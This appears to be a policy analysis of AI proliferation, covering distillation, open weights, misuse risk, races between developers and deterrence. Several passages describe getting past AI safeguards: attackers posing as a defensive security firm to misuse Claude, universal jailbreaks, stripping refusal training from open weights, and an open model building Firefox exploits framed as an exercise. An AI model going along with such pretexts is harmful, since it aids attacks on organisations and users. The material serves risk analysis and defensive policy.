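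The size of the gap between the countries doesn't settle the dispute either. If the compute gap is sevenfold and the compute needed falls threefold a year, a fourfold saving from distillation would cut China's expected lag from 21 months to ln(7/4) / ln 3 years, or about six months, which is close to the gap that observers reported in November. But if better methods alone reduced the compute needed 16-fold a year, the lag would be ln 7 / ln 16 years, or about eight months, even without distillation. There is strong evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models on a huge scale, but it is unproven that this is the main reason they are so close. The evidence better supports calling it one important factor.

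### Training published weights further

Anyone who downloads a model can skip pre-training. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, according to Cloutier and colleagues. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on examples totaling about four billion tokens. Training Qwen2.5-72B on four billion more tokens would add only about 0.02% to the compute Alibaba used to pre-train it.

A developer that does this belongs in R but not in B, because it depends on another developer's weights. It does gain experience with post-training, and that experience is more valuable than it used to be. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, as it reportedly did for Grok 4, free pre-trained weights save a developer only half the total compute, and it still has to learn how to do the reinforcement learning.

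Published weights also make distillation easier, because anyone who has them can record the teacher model's output probabilities and no provider can cut off access. The licence may also permit distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a Western laboratory's model that could lawfully learn from Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. If Moonshot did distil Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Inkling through Kimi.

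This route works only if somebody keeps publishing strong models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. If other publishers did the same, developers that start from downloaded weights could keep improving their existing models for a while but would have no newer ones to start from.

### AI models that do AI research

OpenAI reported in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The term refers to a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour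 range needed a person to step in at least once.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated the share of tasks that agents finished without help. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those taking four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is more informative than the exact share.

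Followers can buy some of this help. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress in the research abilities of publicly available models. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to develop reinforcement-learning environments and study model architectures, and that SenseTime had used it to launch and monitor training runs. In Cottier's case studies, expertise was the second-largest obstacle to building a model, after compute. An agent that can monitor a training run overnight and find the cause of a failure reduces that obstacle, so a company with plenty of chips but few experienced engineers could benefit a great deal.

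The leaders benefit earlier, though. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and estimate that up to 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5. During such periods only the developer can use the model for research. Leaders also have more chips to run copies on. By November, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. A follower with 200 researchers that matched the median for 250 working days would pay $120 million a year at list prices, while OpenAI pays only its own costs.

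AI research assistants probably increase the number of developers who can reach a fixed level of capability, while also helping the leaders extend their lead. In April, Epoch AI thought the leaders' gains were noticeable at most but might widen the gap within a few years. Agents' success rates have roughly doubled since March, which makes a wider gap more likely. But OpenAI expects the supply of compute and the tasks that agents can't do to become the limits on progress.

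### Could the followers continue alone?

A developer that needs answers from a leader's model, but not the model's weights, still counts in B. It is a dependent builder, meaning that it can keep up only while a leader allows it to use the model or fails to stop it. An independent builder would continue without that access, perhaps more slowly.

The clearest test would be to cut a follower off from every leading model and measure how its lag changes. If it depended entirely on those models, the lag would grow by about a day every day. In the example with a seventh of the compute, if the follower were only six months behind because using leading models cut its compute needs four-fold, its lag would grow towards 21 months and then level off. If it were eight months behind because of its own methods, its lag would not change.

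Nobody has run that test, and Lambert doubts that anyone could fully block access. The nearest thing to it is Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos models from the public. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil them, yet about five months after it announced Mythos Preview, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had a similar ability to build complete exploits. Zhipu may still have relied on a leading American model. Anthropic says Zhipu had been collecting answers to security problems from another American developer's top model, after trying Fable first and giving up because Fable's safeguards got in the way. Zhipu may therefore have needed answers from a leading model, but not from Anthropic's in particular. If so, one leading developer's restrictions do little when another sells a suitable substitute.

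A more practical test is to train the same base model with and without a leader's answers, then compare the two versions on many private benchmarks. The followers could do this themselves, but they have little reason to publish the result. A follower's original work also helps show how independent it is. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with new methods such as GRPO, a reinforcement learning technique, but attributes many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, to OpenAI and Google. In Cloutier and colleagues' history, leading laboratories opened each new era and open-model developers then caught up, taking about half as long each time as the time before. Either better distillation or better research could explain the faster catching up. A follower opening the next era would be much stronger evidence of independence.

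A higher score than the teacher's would not show that a developer could build a model without a teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus, largely because it had learned from Opus. His example counts against the claim by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reported by ABC News in September, that China can never get ahead by distilling American models. The leading Chinese developers probably depend partly on those models. They have their own researchers and run large programmes of experiments, so they would continue without American models but would likely fall further behind.

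### How five events change the three counts

Theft can affect either R or B, depending on what the thief takes. Stolen weights let the thief run the model. They may also help the thief build one later, by studying the design and training a new model on the stolen model's outputs without risking a ban. Stolen know-how directly helps the thief build a model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. In written testimony to a House committee, Mahmood lists such espionage alongside distillation as a way to acquire American AI.

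On 16 November, the US government said it would tighten chip export controls. These controls affect R and B but hardly affect Q, because a customer's questions run on the provider's chips. AsiaOne reports that distillation could undercut the controls. Anthropic, which supports them, replies that distilling at scale also takes advanced chips. Both can be right, since a follower that distils needs fewer chips but still needs a great many. An article in Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come so close with far less compute.

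The table uses the same imaginary world as before, with four builders, two million organisations with accounts, and 3,000 with suitable servers but no weights. The capability level stays fixed, and each event happens separately.

| Event | Q | R | B at first | B later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer publishes its weights | Slightly up | Up from 4 to 3,004 | Stays at 4 | May rise, as others study the model and train on its outputs |
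| All four use staged access and admit only 200 organisations | Down from 2 million to about 200 | Stays at 4 | Stays at 4 | Rises more slowly, because fewer followers have a teacher |
| A thief with servers steals the weights | Up by 1 at most | Up from 4 to 5 | Stays at 4 | Up by 1 at most, if the thief also has the chips and staff to train |
| Training gets cheaper and two more companies build the model | Slightly up, if they sell to customers the others refuse | Up from 4 to 6 | Up from 4 to 6 | Keeps rising if the price keeps falling |
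| Governments tighten chip export controls | Almost no change | Stays at 4, but fewer than 3,000 can join if someone publishes weights | Stays at 4 | Rises more slowly, unless the affected country makes enough chips of its own |

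## Does misuse depend on who can build or on who can use?

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a biological weapon. A small criminal or terrorist group can't train a frontier model, but it needs only a model that is good enough for its purpose and will help. The risk from such groups therefore depends mainly on R at a fixed, dangerous level of capability, because anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. It depends on Q only to the extent that providers' safeguards fail. The number of builders matters indirectly, since any builder may publish its weights.

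### From intent to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages. A developer creates a capability, people gain access to it, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, gets into an arms manufacturer's files, and sells them to a foreign state.

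An attacker can fail at several points along this path. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

*N* × *a* × *s* × *k* × *d*

*N* is the number of people or groups who want to use AI to cause a particular harm, and *a* is the share of them who can access a capable enough model. Of those with access, a share *s* get the model's help despite any safeguards. Of those who get help, a share *k* have the other skills and materials they need, and a share *d* of their attempts get past the defences. The table uses invented numbers, with *N* = 1,000.

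| Situation | *a* | *s* | *k* | *d* | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models only | 50% | 2% | 10% | 20% | 0.2 |
| A developer publishes the weights | 50% | 100% | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| The same, with better defences | 50% | 100% | 10% | 5% | 2.5 |
| The same, but the attack needs difficult laboratory work | 50% | 100% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1 |

In this example, publishing the weights makes successful attacks 50 times as common. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the few people who can defeat good safeguards are also more likely to have the other skills.

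The level of capability that matters for misuse stays fixed as frontier models improve. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid can still do so after OpenAI releases a better one, unless the grid's operators improve their defences. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* therefore separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Policies against terrorist misuse are of the second kind.

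### How well safeguards work

Safeguards on closed models sometimes fail. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to spy on other organisations. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, reports that the group tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests, and Claude then did 80–90% of the work on its own. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. These figures come from Anthropic itself.

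Other closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or general methods of getting around a model's refusals, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix weaknesses it learns about. Anthropic detected and disrupted the espionage campaign, which no developer could have done if the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers.

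Once a model's weights are public, the main safeguard left is its training to refuse harmful requests, which people with the weights can often reverse easily. In AISI's July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, safeguards did little to hinder the testers. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past those refusals with little effort.

How often a model refuses depends on how openly harmful the request is. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without an openly malicious purpose. Security professionals make requests like these for good reasons, so a model that refused them all would be much less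 useful to defenders.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than American ones. CAISI left the model's refusal training in place, so the results show how much help someone could get through prompts alone. Someone who altered the weights could get more.

GLM-5.3 did no better. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison comes from a competitor of Zhipu, but the two government institutes had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2.

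Attackers may not need their own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host the model and sell access to it, with whatever safeguards they choose. Hosts can screen text and images with Shieldstral, a filter released by the French developer Mistral, but they don't have to. The best count for misuse is therefore R plus the part of Q whose providers don't effectively prevent harmful use. Publishing weights can raise both. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan calls the likely result "safety arbitrage", meaning that malicious users look for the system that restricts them least.

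### What GLM-5.3 did with published security fixes

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested what an attacker with modest skill and money could do with an open-weight model. It studied the "patch gap", the time between when a software maker publishes a security fix and when users receive it. During this time, the fix can show attackers where the flaw is.

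The researchers targeted six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each version, they gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on that version's release date. It produced a working attack on all six, in as little as 12 hours. If someone had used one of these versions to visit a web page the attacker controlled, the attacker could have read files on their computer. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, which the researchers had described to the model as a security exercise.

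Each successful attack took about $1,000 of computing, not counting preparation. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000 in API fees, including building a realistic test environment, or more than $16,000 per version. The researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome and never succeeded. A criminal would also have to get people to visit the page and find a way to profit from their files. Even so, an organised criminal group could easily afford $100,000, which is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

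GLM-5.3 did most of the skilled work, so *k* was high and the outcome depended mostly on *d*. Defenders can still lower *d*. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a flaw that nobody had made public. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, but attackers still have several days between them.

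So far there is little public evidence of serious harm. On 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of an immediate wave of major attacks, but investigators can take a long time to trace an attack and may never learn which model the attacker used.

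### A trial with 153 novices

Access to a model is a much poorer guide to harm when the attacker also has to do practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants worked with a harmless one. One group of 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and the people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

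| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. AI helped people start the procedures and get further through them, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about the materials needed for the hardest task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach a novice more than reading instructions.

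Everyone in the AI group had access to a strong model without its usual filters, so *a* and *s* were both close to 100%. Yet only four of the 77 completed the core tasks, and about as many people completed them without AI. Treating access as equivalent to harm would therefore have overstated how many people were newly able to do this work. Even those who succeeded had not shown that they could produce a weapon, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and split the process into separate tasks.

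The trial can't rule out that AI helps with biology. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. An increase of that size could matter a great deal if many people tried and a single success could cause a pandemic. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer, might benefit more than the novices did. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

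Qi Haotian, in a reply to Chan, argues that the most serious risks come from combinations of conditions. AI tools for designing biological material, for example, are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and people can get materials across borders. The evidence fits this view. A dangerous level of R is a good warning sign for cyberattacks, because the model can carry out most of the attack on a computer. For biological attacks, analysts also need to know how many people have the skills, equipment and materials.

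### Why the number of builders still matters

A small group has to wait until somebody publishes the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model. Suppose developer *i* first reaches level *c* on date *b*ᵢ and then withholds its weights for a time *h*ᵢ, which is infinite if it never publishes them. Leaving theft aside, the weights of a model at that level become public on date

*T* = the earliest value of *b*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ among all developers

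A cautious developer can therefore keep a capability out of circulation only until a less cautious one matches it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but Zhipu specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu published the weights after only two weeks of safety testing. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this kind of work. Those restrictions apply only to their own models, so Zhipu's release determined when everyone else could run a similar one.

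Each additional builder can make *T* earlier but not later. If every builder had an independent 20% chance of publishing its weights, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, with four builders and 87% with nine. Real decisions aren't independent, because developers watch one another and a government could restrict all the developers in its country at once. Still, Bernardi and colleagues expect that as the number of developers grows, their decisions about safeguards will vary more, and some countries will probably remain permissive.

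### Preparing before a capability spreads

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread or by forecasting the capability earlier.

Toner proposes an alternative to nonproliferation, the strategy that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recommend in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Nonproliferation would use controls on chips, weights and model behaviour to keep dangerous capabilities from malicious actors indefinitely. Toner accepts that a single AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic. But she argues that because the cost of reaching a fixed capability keeps falling, the authorities would have to watch ever smaller actors,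 and the controls would become more intrusive and less effective. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less uranium each year, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land.

According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with access to Anthropic's model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the about five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, a substantial benefit of staged access. However, someone still has to fix each flaw and get the fix to users, and the Firefox experiment showed that published fixes can help attackers before users install them. Hospitals and power companies that update their systems slowly may get little protection from a five-month buffer.

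Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to plan these preparations. They assume that a capability has already spread, and ask how society could reduce the harm at each later stage. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. The cyberattack examples below are theirs, and the biological attack examples are from Toner.

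| Type of measure | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements to find and prosecute attackers | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defence | AI tools that find and repair flaws | Protective equipment and better disease monitoring |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals and plans for rapid repair | Capacity to produce treatments quickly |

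Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should invest mainly in this capacity. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and nonproliferation could collapse if a single breakthrough made training much cheaper. Resilience spreads protection across many institutions, and measures such as DNA screening also work against attackers who don't use AI.

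Their main precedent is software that searches automatically for flaws in other software. It has outperformed unaided people for years and is freely available, and defenders have come to rely on it. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, including a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are exposed now. They also acknowledge that the US government has done little to build resilience, which is a serious weakness in a proposal that depends on adapting to new dangers.

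Some fields may also favour attackers however well defenders prepare. Heim and Pilz suggest in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that biotechnology may be one. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines within days, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer, so defenders might respond too slowly even with a better AI model than the attacker's. Heim and Pilz want governments to act early on such capabilities and, if necessary, delay their spread substantially, including by controlling access to computing power.

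The two sides are closer than the word "nonproliferation" implies. Toner supports limited delays, and she has found that many people who call for nonproliferation actually want to delay open releases by a year or two. They mostly disagree about how much a given delay would restrict freedom and whether defenders would use the time. The case for adaptation looks strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. In biology, a longer delay is worth more because defences take longer to build. But the practical obstacles in the Hong trial also provide some protection, and measures such as DNA screening can make them harder to overcome. Toner warns that very fast progress could defeat her strategy too, particularly if several new threats arrived at once.

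### When the ability to build matters directly

States are the main exception to the rule that attackers depend on other people's models. A government with capable developers in its country may be able to get a powerful model without waiting for anyone to publish weights, and can have it trained without safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan think hostile states in particular can match the frontier within months. For such states, B is a better measure of the threat, and chip controls may delay them more than restrictions on customers would.

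But states also use other countries' models when it suits them. If Anthropic's attribution is right, a country with several strong developers of its own backed the group that misused Claude in 2025. Q therefore still matters for espionage. States also have more to lose from retaliation than terrorists do, so more states could carry out a devastating attack than would choose to. A state without capable developers is in much the same position as a criminal group, although it has more money to rent servers or steal weights.

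Specialised scientific models are another exception. Heim and Pilz give the example of models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host. Such a model could help someone develop a biological weapon but might not take much compute to train. Chan singles out tools for designing proteins and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) as especially risky.

If a university group can afford to train such a model, B at that capability may be large even while only a few companies can build a frontier model. Withholding one developer's weights then achieves little, because others can train a substitute. Laws that apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may not cover these models. Users still need training in biology, suitable data and a laboratory, so for these models, controlling DNA orders and dangerous materials may be more effective than controlling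 chips.

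## Does a race between developers depend on who can build or on who can use?

In a race, developers cut back on safety work because a rival might build more advanced AI first. Only those who can build models near the frontier can do that, so the danger depends mainly on how many such builders there are, how far ahead the leader is, and what the rivals believe about its lead. Ordinary customers aren't in the race, but their spending can speed it up, and governments' use of AI can make winning matter more.

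In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability work so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed him. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

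### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of such a race, which later papers still build on. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

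Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as

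*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would reduce that to 40%. If the top two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might produce, with µ = 1, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

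| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, teams ranked third or lower do not affect the leader's choice. Extra teams add to the danger only because the top two tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams. The average lead is µ/(*n* + 1), which is µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five.

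Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team then can't tell whether the race is close, and a small cut in safety improves its odds of winning only slightly. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a much stronger reason to cut safety.

Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for far more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

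These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or *e* for real companies. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter. It does not include Q, the number of actors who can query an AI model, or R, the number who can run one. B, the number of builders, matters only near the front. If cheaper training lets ten more companies match last year's best AI model, the leader has no new reason to hurry unless one of them gets close to this year's.

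### When rivals can respond to one another

Armstrong's model has each team choose only once, but real developers can change course along the way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the better model gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, both race. When it is high, a firm that is ahead eventually pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. For risks in between, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

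Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The two results are compatible because in a single choice, a team can use information only to work out how much safety it has to give up, while in a repeated one it can also use it to respond to a rival's move. Developers that release several models a year are closer to the repeated case, so openness about internal progress probably helps more than it hurts. It might not help in the last weeks before a finish that everyone considered decisive.

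Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition adds to the speed and risk of AI development. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three competing laboratories, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for the laboratories' joint benefit would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the difference between the two cases is more informative than the absolute figures.

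Each laboratory hurries because it wants the commercial prize for arriving first and because it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Removing only the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The figure is 69% if the starting risk is 25%, and lower again if the other incentive is removed first. Making every laboratory devote a quarter of its compute to safety, while letting them race, would lower the risk only from 75% to 54%. Adding laboratories raises the total risk in Gan's calibrated cases.

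Gan's model also has a case in which no laboratory is ahead and all are careful. If all the laboratories published their capability findings at once, none could gain a lead by hurrying, and they would slow down to the pace set by the common rule. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, level teams take no precautions, because a slightly more reckless team can still win. So being level may be very safe or very dangerous, depending on whether a developer can get ahead by cutting corners. Publishing weights wouldn't be enough to produce Gan's safe case, since developers publish late and keep much of their research to themselves.

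Evidence on how people behave in such a contest is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took them 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

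Unplanned analyses suggested that players responded to each other. They were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, and tended to do so more when they were behind. The effect of being behind was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not another. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt every developer. The experiment modestly supports the idea that a rival's behaviour matters, but it is very weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a company.

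### What a scenario needs to record

For this risk, a scenario should give how many developers are near the frontier, how large the lead is, and what rivals believe about it. In late 2026, two or three developers were at the frontier and perhaps seven to nine were within a year of it. The relevant count depends on how quickly a follower could overtake the leader.

How much a lead in months matters depends on the pace of progress. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the leader needs 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three to cover the second. A rival six months behind on the same path would be less than halfway up the scale when the leader finished. The current American lead over China of six to nine months might therefore matter little while progress is steady, but a great deal if AI research began to speed itself up.

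The value of a lead also depends on how predictable the race is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the frontrunner's chance of winning, if neither side races, as

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its advantage in capability and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. An advantage of 1 gives it an 88% chance if σ is 0.5, but only 62% if σ is 2.

A developer that thinks a rival is a month behind will hurry even if it is wrong, so beliefs matter separately from the facts. Beliefs about what the winner will gain also matter. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race between states to the expectation that the first to reach artificial general intelligence will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials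 who consider falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. Two scenarios with the same builders and the same lead can therefore carry quite different risks, depending on what the participants believe.

### Deterring builders and keeping weapons from users

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends nonproliferation to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other rogue actors, who would use them. It recommends deterrence against rival states, which could build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks). Its third policy, competitiveness, includes adopting AI widely at home.

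*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might start with spying and cyberattacks, and in the extreme they might bomb data centres. Expecting this should deter every state from trying. The threat is suited to deterring builders because frontier training needs huge data centres that are hard to hide, while a criminal group running a downloaded model may need only a few rented servers.

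The main criticism of deterrence is that states can't see each other's progress well enough. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and respond too late. Chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but progress may come from better algorithms, as it did with DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could also come too fast for spies to report it, or they could miss it because there are many laboratories to watch. A spy who can check on a rival's progress can usually steal its secrets too.

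Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. They want states to agree on inspections and escalating responses, so that sabotage doesn't come as a surprise. Their clearest red line is AI that develops its own successors without human involvement. They expect that process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

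They are right that MAIM didn't create the problem. But a policy of attacking early makes each misreading more dangerous, and the inspections that would reduce misreadings require cooperation, which rivals in a race tend to lack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM can work only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. Rehman and his co-authors at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so the threat may give it little reason to stop.

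The two halves of the strategy also require conflicting levels of security. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a regime based on sabotage largely needs projects to be secure enough to keep their models from non-state groups, yet open enough for other states to watch and disrupt the projects. A laboratory that protected its weights perfectly would help keep R low, but its rivals would find it harder to judge how close it was to winning.

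### Does power come from inventing AI or from adopting it?

So far, whoever builds first has won. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes that this holds for economic power. In his 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he separates a country's capacity to produce new inventions from its capacity to spread them through its economy. He calls the second "diffusion capacity" and thinks it is often the better guide to long-term growth.

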